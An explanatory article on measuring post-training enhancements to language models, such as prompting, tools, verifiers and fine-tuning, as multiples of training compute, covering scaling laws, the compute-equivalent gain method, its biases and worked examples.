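# Measuring post-training improvements to AI models as multiples of training compute

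## Training compute as a yardstick for AI capability

AI developers can get a better model by training a new one with more computing power or by improving how an existing one works, for instance by connecting it to a web browser, showing it a solved example before each question, or teaching it to reason at length before it answers. The first approach has an obvious measure, the amount of arithmetic used in training, or training compute. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure the second approach on the same scale, so that they can describe an improvement as equivalent to, say, five times as much training compute. They call this figure the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase for the unimproved model to score as well on a given test. The method depends on earlier research on how a model's ability grows with its training compute.

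### How a model is made and used

Most of this research concerns language models, which are programs that predict text. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train a model in two phases. The first and usually larger phase is pretraining, in which they run a huge body of text through the model. At each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model's error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

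A model that has only been pretrained can continue a text but is poor at following requests. In post-training, developers address this by training the model further on a far smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers, or by rewarding it for answers that people or automatic checks approve of. Using the finished model is called inference, during which its parameters stay fixed and it generates one token at a time.

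Compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) gave the usual way to count them in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Running one token through a model takes about two FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training therefore takes roughly 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 language model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Inference needs only the first two FLOP per parameter, so Chinchilla would have to write about four billion answers of a thousand tokens each to use as much compute as its pretraining did.

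People usually compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, so 2 OOM is a factor of 100. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, or one order of magnitude about every 17 months. Many published figures are estimates, though. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI has sometimes inferred a language model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks (standard tests), and using those estimates as evidence of how scores depend on compute would be circular.

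### Scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes, from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, and found that the loss falls as a power law in model size, in data and in compute. For compute, with the other choices made well, their fit was

$$L(C) \propto C^{-0.05}.$$

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21 percent. These returns are small but very regular. On a log-log plot, the points lie near a straight line over several orders of magnitude, so a developer can train a few small models and extend the line to estimate the loss of a large one. Later versions of the law add a floor, L = L∞ + A·C^-α, because text is never wholly predictable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, cautions that the slope differs between experimental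 regimes and that the law is a local fit to data, not a theorem.

Nobody buys a model for its loss, however. Scores on tests that people care about also rise with compute, along an S-shaped curve. They stay near guessing level while the model is too weak for the test, climb in the middle, and flatten near the ceiling. In symbols, with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^-t),

$$\text{score} = y_0 + h\,\sigma(a + \beta \log_{10} C),$$

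where y₀ is the bottom of the curve, h its height, and a and β set where and how steeply it climbs. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested this on 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, over five orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers fitted curves to the weaker models only and checked them against the stronger ones. One order of magnitude ahead, the average error was six percentage points for scores on a whole benchmark. Single tasks were much less regular, and some sat flat and then jumped. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) builds on the same rough shape.

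In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models from 2022 to 2026, far more than earlier work, to estimate the scores that the best post-trained models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They used the 98th percentile to exclude flukes. At 10^24 FLOP, this score was 54 percent on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 56 percent on MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge. The curve relating these scores to compute hardly moved over time on four of the six benchmarks, but it kept rising on mathematics, so later models scored better with the same pretraining compute. Models straight out of pretraining were already close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but well below it on mathematics and instruction following. Pretraining compute is therefore a good guide to what a model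 knows but a worse one to how well it solves maths problems, which also depends on post-training.

### Compute-optimal training

A FLOP count measures how much arithmetic went into training a model, regardless of how well the developers used it. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOPs, so the same amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text.

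Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and came to a different answer. Size and text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the budget should go into about 3.2 times as much of each. They put part of the disagreement down to how Kaplan and colleagues had measured short runs. Those losses came from partway through longer runs, and a run planned to be short from the start would have done better. The loss formula that they fitted makes it clear where the waste arises:

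$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text. The second term is the extra loss from a model that is too small, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. With a fixed compute budget, reducing one of these terms increases the other, and the best split between model size and text minimizes their sum. Researchers call a model with this split compute-optimal. Training a badly proportioned model uses most of the FLOP to reduce a term that is already small.

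Hoffmann and colleagues then tested this at full scale. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times the text, using the same compute. On MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0. This is only one pair of large runs, and Chinchilla also used a slightly different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), but three ways of fitting the smaller runs had all supported the same conclusion. The team estimated that training a model of Gopher's size optimally would take about 17 times the compute Gopher got.

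Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the Chinchilla proportions of model size to training data reach a given loss with two to four times less compute at the scale of the largest models of the time. The FLOP count of an oversized model from before 2022 therefore overstates the compute needed for its capability by roughly that factor, and anyone who uses such a model as the target an improvement has to match will overstate the improvement. Epoch AI's 2023 study dealt with this by replacing each model's actual compute with the compute that a well-proportioned model would have needed for the same loss.

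The Chinchilla rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use now often deliberately train a small model on far more text than that, because small models cost less to run. This choice looks wasteful when measured by training compute alone.

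### Compute as a common unit

Compute was attractive as a unit because test scores are hard to compare. Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that accuracy, chess-style ratings and loss are different units, and that even on one test a point is not always the same size. For example, they consider going from 94.99 to 99.99 percent much more impressive than going from 89 to 94. On a plain S-curve running from 0 to 100 percent, the first gain takes over nine times as many orders of magnitude of compute as the second. FLOP, by contrast, are a countable input to every model.

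Hernandez and Brown measured how many FLOP later image classifiers needed in training to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 model that set off the deep learning boom. By 2019, the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. This factor is sensitive to small differences in accuracy, because accuracy rises slowly near the end of training. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been a factor of 30 instead of 44.

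Hernandez and Brown also proposed a version of what is now called effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If a new training recipe needs a quarter of the FLOP for the same result, a run of 10^24 FLOP with that recipe counts as 4 × 10^24 FLOP with the old one. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold and efficiency on image classification 25-fold, which they multiplied to get a 7.5-million-fold rise. They called this part of the paper speculative, with good reason, since it applies an efficiency figure from image classification to all of AI. They also noted a deeper limit. The compute an old method would need to do something only a new method can do is sometimes an astronomical number without much meaning. For such cases, they recommended looking at the whole curve of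 performance against compute.

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) used training compute itself as the score for models that learn to play video games, where points are an uneven measure of skill. In the shooting game StarPilot, for example, a player gets one point per enemy destroyed and ten for reaching the end of the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some aiming and dodging, and averaging 15 or 20 takes little more skill. The paper therefore defined a model's "intrinsic performance" as the least compute needed to train a model of any size in the same family to the same number of points. Plotted this way, the jagged learning curves became smooth. The best models fall on a straight line by definition, so the line isn't evidence that skill rises steadily with compute. The definition does make it possible to compare how model size and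 practice contribute to performance.

Ho and colleagues fitted a single trend to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) had estimated a halving time of about nine months for image models. Effective compute has since become a standard quantity in forecasts and in debates over legal limits on training runs.

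The multiplier varies more than these trends suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They also found that gains do not simply multiply. A set of improvements whose separate factors had a product of 21.7 gave a factor of 7.9 when combined. Both results come from small models, with under 30 million parameters, and concern only pretraining. Still, they are a reason to check the scale at which any multiple was measured and the older method used for comparison.

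### Gains that come after pretraining

None of the studies of efficiency covers what happens to a model once pretraining is over, and Ho and colleagues excluded it explicitly. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, took it up. They called such techniques post-training enhancements and sorted them into five kinds:

- tools, such as a web browser in which the model can look things up;
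- prompting, such as asking the model to work through a problem step by step;
- scaffolding, meaning a program around the model that, for example, hands parts of a job to several copies of it and keeps their notes;
- choosing among solutions, such as having the model answer a question twenty times and taking the most common answer;
- better data for fine-tuning (further training on a small, selected set), such as a carefully cleaned collection of science and maths texts.

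Reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to make good use of long chains of intermediate steps, is another such enhancement, though it became common after Davidson and colleagues wrote. Enhancements use little compute compared with pretraining. The fine-tuning they examined typically took under 1 percent of the original training compute. Because each kind of enhancement helps on different tests, they faced the same problem as Hernandez and Brown and also used training compute as the common unit.

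Training compute may not work as well as a unit for post-training improvements. A better pretraining recipe and a bigger pretraining run both lower the loss, which tends to help on most tasks at once, whereas giving a model a calculator helps with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues said that an enhancement worth five times the compute on one benchmark need not be as useful overall as five times the compute. Longer thinking raises a different difficulty because it uses more compute for every answer. Hernandez and Brown had deliberately counted only training compute, since they cared more about which systems people could build than about what it costs to run them.

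A gain from a web browser or from longer thinking can be expressed as a multiple of training compute if a larger pretraining run would have produced the same score without the help. Such a run exists for a sum that a bigger model gets right unaided, but no amount of pretraining would let a model answer a question about this morning's news without looking it up. Most enhancements fall between these cases.

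## How a gain is converted into a multiple of training compute

Davidson and colleagues calculate the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) in four steps:

1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score p on a test, without the enhancement.
2. Add the enhancement to the same model and measure the new score, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would score p*.
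4. Divide the two to get the CEG:

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP answers 40 percent of a test correctly, and 50 percent when each question comes with a few solved examples. If its developer would have needed to train it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP to reach 50 percent without the examples, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of the examples is 5.

Under this definition, both training runs should be compute-optimal, since otherwise C and C′ include wasted FLOP. The extra compute in C′ has to be used for more pretraining of the same general kind, because training on practice questions for the test would be another enhancement. Both models should also come from one family, meaning models of different sizes with the same architecture and training method, because the relation between compute and score differs between families. A CEG is therefore specific to a test,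 a family and a starting size.

Steps 1 and 2 only require running a test twice. Step 3 is hard because usually nobody has trained the larger model. Davidson and colleagues estimated C′ from other researchers' published scores rather than running their own experiments. They either compared two models or fitted a curve to several.

### A lower bound from two models

Sometimes a small model with the enhancement outscores a larger model without it. As long as scores don't fall as compute rises, a model without the enhancement would need more training compute than the larger model used to match the small model's score. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the small model's is therefore a lower bound on the CEG.

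In 2021, for example, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 7,500 mathematical word problems, then trained a copy of each model as a "verifier" to estimate how likely a proposed solution is to be correct. At test time, the original model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the one the verifier rated highest became the answer. With a verifier, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored higher than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that had the same fine-tuning but no verifier.

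OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so by the 6ND formula the ratio of training compute equals the ratio of parameters. Davidson and colleagues put it at 26 and concluded that the verifier's CEG is greater than 26. (175 divided by 6 is 29. Their figure fits 6.7 billion parameters, the size they use for the same small GPT-3 elsewhere in the paper.)

Training the verifier took only about 0.05 percent of the pretraining compute. Using it takes about 200 times the compute of a single answer, because the model has to write 100 solutions and the verifier has to read them. Running a 6.7-billion-parameter model 200 times takes seven or eight times as much arithmetic as running the 175-billion-parameter model once. The CEG covers only the training compute the verifier saves, so Davidson and colleagues list the added inference compute separately.

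Such a lower bound also depends on which models the experimenters had. GPT-3 models of 6.7 and 175 billion parameters can give a bound of at most 26, even if the enhancement is really worth a factor of a thousand. Google's PaLM models came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, all trained on the same amount of text, so comparisons between them give either 9 or 67. Both numbers appear repeatedly in the survey. An enhancement with a CEG "above 67" has not been shown to be better than one with a CEG "above 26", because the difference may come entirely from which model sizes were available.

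When several pairs of models qualified on one benchmark, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the pair with the highest ratio. This is the right choice if the enhancement is equivalent to the same multiple of training compute at every model size, because each ratio is a lower bound and the highest one is then the most informative. If the multiple varies with size, keeping the highest ratio selects the size at which the enhancement looks best.

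### Reading the gain off a fitted curve

With enough models of different sizes, a researcher can fit a scaling curve, f, that gives the score of an unenhanced model for any amount of training compute. Reading the curve backwards gives the compute for any score, and so

$$\text{CEG} \approx \frac{f^{-1}(p^*)}{C}.$$

Fitting a curve to scores from models of different sizes produces an estimate instead of a bound, and it works even when no larger model is available for a direct comparison. Davidson and colleagues recommend it only when there are scores at three or more sizes and a simple curve fits them well.

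In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues improved on the verifier by changing what it learned from. The earlier verifier learned from whether the final answer was right ("outcome supervision"), so its training rewarded it for approving bad reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. Lightman's team instead had people mark every step of the reasoning ("process supervision") and trained the verifier to predict those marks. This raised the score on a mathematics benchmark by about 8 percentage points over the best verifier trained on outcomes.

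To express 8 points as compute, Davidson and colleagues used two results for verifiers trained on outcomes, 52 percent with a smaller model and 72 percent with a model that had roughly 200 times the pretraining compute. They assumed that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A gain of 8 points is then 8/20 of the way from one model to the other on a logarithmic scale, and

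$$200^{8/20} \approx 8.$$

The fit is weak because a straight line passes through any two points, whatever the true curve looks like. Errors in the compute ratio have a fairly small effect on the CEG. If the larger model had used 100 times the compute instead of 200, the CEG would be 6, and with 400 times it would be 11. The CEG is more sensitive to the scores. A gain of 6 points would give a CEG of 5, and a gain of 10 would give 14.

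The baseline already had a verifier, so the figure of 8 measures only what process supervision adds to one. It doesn't include the value of the verifier itself or the human work of labeling. Lightman's team collected labels for 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take over 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

### The slope of the baseline

The calculation for process supervision is a special case of a general formula. Suppose an unenhanced model gains b points for every order of magnitude (OOM) of training compute, and an enhancement adds d points. To match it by training alone, the developer needs

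$$d = b\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C'}{C}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{CEG} = 10^{\,d/b}.$$

Because the slope b is in the exponent, the CEG is very sensitive to it. An enhancement that adds 10 points has a CEG of 10 on a test where b is 10, 100 where b is 5, and 100,000 where b is 2. A very high CEG can therefore mean either that the enhancement helps a lot or that more training compute hardly helps at all.

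A small b also magnifies errors in the measured gain. Misjudging the gain by one point changes the CEG by a factor of 1.26 when b is 10, and by a factor of 3.2 when b is 2. The method is therefore least accurate on the tests where a given gain produces the largest multiples.

The survey includes estimates for Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers. Davidson and colleagues fitted straight lines to PaLM's scores and estimated that the fine-tuning was worth 5 times the training compute on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1,700 times on the competition problems of MATH. Adding majority voting, which takes the most common of many answers, raised the multiple to 6 on GSM8K and 1,200,000 on MATH. It is hard to believe that voting is worth 1.2 times the compute on one mathematics test and 700 times on another. Davidson and colleagues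 called some of these figures implausibly high and suspected the straight-line model. The PaLM models used for the fit span a factor of only 67 in compute, so any multiple above 67 relies on the line continuing past the largest model tested.

Epoch AI, which used a similar method on reasoning models in 2025, cautioned that when the multiple is this large, C′ may correspond to a training run that nobody could carry out. A run many orders of magnitude larger than today's largest would need more text than exists. Developers could make up the difference with synthetic text, but that would probably change the scaling curve.

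The formula fails when the baseline score falls as models get larger. On Aqua, a set of algebra questions, Davidson and colleagues found that a 175-billion-parameter model did worse than a 52-billion-parameter one from the same family. They calculated a CEG of 0.05 for chain-of-thought prompting, which would mean it had done harm, although it raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points. They described the estimate as meaningless.

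### A worked example on an S-curve

Real scores follow an S-curve more closely than a straight line, so the slope changes along the way even on a single test. A toy example makes the effect easy to see. Let the score of an unenhanced model be

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = 1.5\,(\log_{10} C - 25).$$

A model trained with 10^25 FLOP has x = 0 and scores 50 percent. Suppose an enhancement raises this score to 80 percent. The curve reaches 80 percent when 1.5x = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so x = 0.92. The enhancement is therefore equivalent to 0.92 orders of magnitude of extra compute, and its CEG is 10^0.92, or about 8. The table also gives results for higher scores. Its last column shows the result of assuming that the score keeps rising at the rate it has at 50 percent, which is 37.5 points per order of magnitude.

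| Enhanced score | Extra compute needed (OOM) | CEG from the S-curve | CEG from a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.92 | 8 | 6 |
| 95% | 1.96 | 92 | 16 |
| 98% | 2.59 | 390 | 19 |
| 99% | 3.06 | 1,160 | 20 |

Going from 95 to 98 percent adds 3 points but more than quadruples the CEG. The CEG can also depend heavily on the shape that the researcher assumes. The straight-line and S-curve columns nearly agree at 80 percent but differ by a factor of 20 at 98 percent.

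In this toy model, the CEG depends only on the odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Moving from 50 to 80 percent raises the odds from 1 to 4, a factor of 4. The CEG is that factor raised to the power 1.54, which is set by the steepness of the curve. As the score approaches 100 percent, the odds and the CEG both grow without limit.

Near the top of the curve, a single question can change the CEG substantially. If the test has 100 questions and the enhanced model gets 98 right, the CEG is 390. One more mistake would lower it to about 210, and one fewer would raise it to 1,160. The assumed ceiling matters as much. If the curve levels off at 99 percent instead of 100, with the steepness unchanged, the CEG for a score of 98 percent rises from 390 to about 1,100. If the answer key is wrong on two questions in every hundred, the curve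 levels off at 98 percent, and no amount of compute corresponds to that score. A CEG is most trustworthy when both scores lie in the middle of the curve and models on either side of p* have taken the test.

### Biases in the comparison

Davidson and colleagues list several possible problems with the published scores they used. The most common is that the baseline models' sizes were poorly matched to the amount of training text. Google trained all three PaLM sizes on 780 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per parameter for the largest model and nearly 100 for the smallest. The Chinchilla rule of thumb is 20. The largest model therefore scored lower than its compute allowed, which makes baseline scores appear to rise more slowly with compute and inflates the CEG.

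The smallest PaLM model, by contrast, was trained on more text than was optimal for its compute, which by itself would lower the CEG. But the largest model differs from the rule of thumb by a factor of 14 and the smallest by a factor of only 5, so the net bias is probably upwards, as Davidson and colleagues assumed.

GPT-3 has the same problem, which weakens the verifier result. The 175-billion-parameter model was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. A compute-optimal model with the same training compute might have outperformed the small model with its verifier. "Greater than 26" is therefore a safe bound for the GPT-3 models as OpenAI built them, but not for the compute-optimal models in the definition.

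A baseline can also be too steep. Epoch AI fitted its 2025 curve to OpenAI's successive GPT models. Later models in that series had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so a curve that attributes the whole improvement to compute overstates how much compute helps. Epoch AI warned that its estimate for reasoning training could be too low as a result.

Sometimes the two models come from different families and differ in architecture and training data as well as compute. Two of the 13 estimates in the survey by Davidson and colleagues have this problem, including the one for Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator. There is no simple correction, because one can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference comes from the enhancement.

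Researchers who invent an enhancement usually choose the benchmarks for presenting it, and they have a reason to prefer those where it does well. They are also more likely to include a larger unenhanced model when their smaller enhanced model beats it, and readers can't calculate a CEG from the paper without that comparison. The highest multiples may therefore come from tests where extra compute happened to help little, and may not carry over to other tests.

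Davidson and colleagues accept that single estimates are noisy, but argue that many of them together are informative. Combining estimates reduces random errors, but not errors that all point the same way, and undertrained baselines and benchmarks that favor the enhancement both tend to push the multiples up. However, many of the estimates are lower bounds, so the real gain could be well above them. Davidson and colleagues give the survey's typical range as 5 to 30. That is decent evidence that an enhancement can be worth roughly one order of magnitude of compute on tests where it helps, but poor evidence for ranking one enhancement above another.

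### More compute to match, or less compute for the same score

The multiple is defined as how much more training compute an unenhanced model would need to match a given enhanced model. It could also be defined as how much less compute an enhanced model would need to match the score of a given unenhanced model. Davidson and colleagues consider both definitions valid, but note that they give the same result only when the enhancement is worth the same multiple at every scale.

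Suppose an unenhanced model scores 40 percent at 10^25 FLOP and gains 10 points per order of magnitude of training compute. With an enhancement, it scores 50 percent at 10^25 FLOP and gains 15 points per order of magnitude, so the enhancement helps larger models more. The unenhanced model would need ten times the compute to reach 50 percent, but the enhanced model could score 40 percent with 1/4.6 of the compute, because a 10-point drop at its steeper rate is only two-thirds of an order of magnitude. The enhancement is therefore worth a multiple of 10 or 4.6, depending on which model's score is matched.

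The two numbers differ because they come from different parts of the curves. The factor of 10 compares an enhanced model at 10^25 FLOP with an unenhanced one at 10^26, and the factor of 4.6 compares an enhanced model at 2.2 × 10^24 with an unenhanced one at 10^25. Starting from an unenhanced model at 10^26 FLOP, the saving would also be a factor of 10. A CEG that changes with scale is therefore better written as a function than as a single number. Gundlach and colleagues do this for pretraining methods, defining f(C) as the factor such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C.

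Researchers extrapolated the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM to the amounts of compute in use in 2017 and got a factor of about 77. They also point out that progress that looks exponential when measured against one older method can look like no progress against another.

Nobody has measured such a function for most post-training enhancements. Davidson and colleagues calculated each CEG at the model scale used in the original paper and declined to extrapolate to larger models, though they noted that large models often benefit more. The verifier result, for example, compares a small model with a verifier to a large model without one, so it doesn't show how much the verifier would improve the large model.

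Which definition is better depends on the question. If a developer with a fixed training budget wants to know how much an enhancement would improve its model, the natural measure is the extra training compute needed to match that improvement. Someone who wants to know how small a training run could still produce a given ability needs to know the compute saved instead.

### Undisclosed training compute

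Every version of the calculation needs C, the training compute of the model before the enhancement, and usually that of several related models too. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish these figures. Davidson and colleagues had this problem in 2023 with Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft researchers fine-tuned on answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests, so its CEG should be ChatGPT's training compute divided by Orca's. Nobody outside OpenAI knew ChatGPT's training compute, so they assumed it was between GPT-3's and a tenth of GPT-4's. This put the ratio between 4 and 24, and they took the geometric midpoint to get a CEG of about 10.

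Epoch AI labels each compute estimate in its list of large models by how reliable it is. It inferred some of them, including those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from benchmark scores. To check this method, Epoch AI applied it to models whose compute is known. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, since they may have a different relation between compute and score, and its list gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 or o3.

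A 2.2-fold error in C is tolerable if the CEG is 100 but serious if the CEG is 3. Circularity is a worse problem. If a researcher infers C from the model's score on a fitted curve, and then C′ from the same curve, the result is f⁻¹(p*)/f⁻¹(p). This ratio doesn't depend on the model's real training compute and reflects only the slope of a curve fitted to other models.

It can also be unclear which base model a model was built on. In its 2025 estimates, Epoch AI assumed that o3 was built on GPT-4o, but thought it very possible that OpenAI had used GPT-4.1 instead. It could not do the calculation for the Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok families because there were too few data points to fit a curve. It also could not do it for Google's Gemini, because it had no estimates of compute, or for Meta's Llama, which had no clear reasoning model to compare.

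For models released in 2026, outsiders mostly have to estimate training compute from chip counts. The standard calculation multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the chips reach in practice. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* used this method to estimate Anthropic's Claude Mythos at around 10^27 FLOP, assuming 200,000 chips' worth of computing power running for three months at 40 percent utilisation. Varying only the utilisation from 30 to 50 percent gives estimates from about 0.9 to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, and a two-month run would cut the estimate by a third.

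Public information about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is also not enough to calculate its training compute. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, but calculating the number of FLOP also requires the duration of the run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure that EU law requires, gives the amount of training data only as a range for each type of data. Without the number of parameters, N, a range for the amount of data, D, is not enough to use the 6ND formula.

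Outsiders also cannot assume that a newer model used more compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. These figures cover only the final run. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments, synthetic data and other work.

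In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki disclosed the log-perplexity, or loss, of the company's base models on a fixed body of text kept out of training. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. Researchers could in principle use these figures in place of FLOP, and express an enhancement as the drop in loss that would have improved the score by the same amount.

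A baseline for post-training gains should not change when developers add an enhancement, which makes loss suitable in one respect. Mint's *Explained* (2026) reports that Pachocki lists as a weakness of perplexity that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering it. This is a defect in a measure of overall progress but useful in a baseline. Converting the loss to FLOP would require a scaling law for OpenAI's own models, including the floor below which the loss cannot fall, and Pachocki says that nobody knows where the floor is.

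Comparing models from different companies is also difficult, because developers use different test texts and split text into tokens differently. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text with the same tokens, and reported 0.819. He reads OpenAI's graph as showing that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which would mean that most of the company's progress in that period came after pretraining. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, and a concern that the graph may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text after GPT-4. If his reading is right, the models from those years, except GPT-4.5, are too close together on the pretraining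 scale to estimate the slope of the baseline from them.

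## Prompting, tools, retrieval and fine-tuning

Davidson and colleagues took their examples from work published between 2020 and 2023, when GPT-3 and PaLM were among the largest models. These models are small by today's standards. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. The table gives the range of multiples they found across tests, the one-time compute used for fine-tuning, and the compute per answer relative to the same model without the enhancement. It leaves out human labor, which was substantial for some of these techniques.

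| Enhancement | Multiple of training compute | Fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | 2 to over 26 | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Worked reasoning in the prompt | 1.2 to over 67 | none | up to 10 times |
| Calculator, search and other tools (Toolformer) | 1 to over 20 | 0.1% | about the same |
| More demonstrations of web browsing (WebGPT) | about 13 | 0.01% | about the same |
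| Retrieval of similar text (RETRO) | about 1 to 43 | under 3.3% | under 1.1 times |
| Training on human instructions and preferences (InstructGPT) | 1 to over 3,900 | 0.3% | the same |
| Imitating a larger model (Orca) | about 10 | 2.5% | the same |

### Solved examples in the prompt

The cheapest way to improve a model's answers is to change the text it receives. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown et al. (2020) put a few solved questions before each new one, and GPT-3 continued the pattern. This method, called few-shot prompting, uses no training compute because the model's parameters don't change, but the model has to read the examples again for every question.

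On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 with one example outscored the 175-billion-parameter version with none, for a multiple of more than 26. Part of this gain may come from the example showing the answer format, which the model could otherwise get wrong even when the substance of its answer is correct. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the 6.7-billion-parameter model with several examples outscored a 13-billion-parameter model with none, for a multiple of only about 2. Davidson and colleagues also got 2 on PhysicalQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, but there the larger model had one example too, so the figure measures the gain from adding more examples to the first. The smallest GPT-3 models hardly benefited from examples.

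### Chain-of-thought prompting

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added reasoning between the question and answer in each solved example, and the model then wrote out its own reasoning before answering. With eight such examples, the 540-billion-parameter version of PaLM achieved the best result of its time on the GSM8K word problems, ahead of a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a verifier. The reasoning was up to ten times as long as the answer, and Davidson and colleagues estimated that it raised the compute per answer by up to the same factor.

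On GSM8K and on MAWPS, another set of word problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than moving to the 540-billion-parameter model did, which gives a training-compute multiple of about 9. The multiple was also 9 on questions about sports. On a task that involves joining letters from several words, the 8-billion-parameter model with chain-of-thought prompting outscored the largest model without it, for a multiple of over 67. The gains on the other benchmarks were smaller.

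Davidson and colleagues then made a second estimate from data in Lanham, Brauner and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, who tested Anthropic models of several sizes on eight sets of questions, with and without chain-of-thought prompting. They drew a straight line through the unprompted scores at 52 and 175 billion parameters, against the logarithm of model size, and read off the size at which the line reached the prompted score of the 52-billion-parameter model. The results were much lower:

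| Test | Multiple |
|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 1.7 |
| ARC, harder questions (school science) | 1.5 |
| ARC, easier questions | 1.4 |
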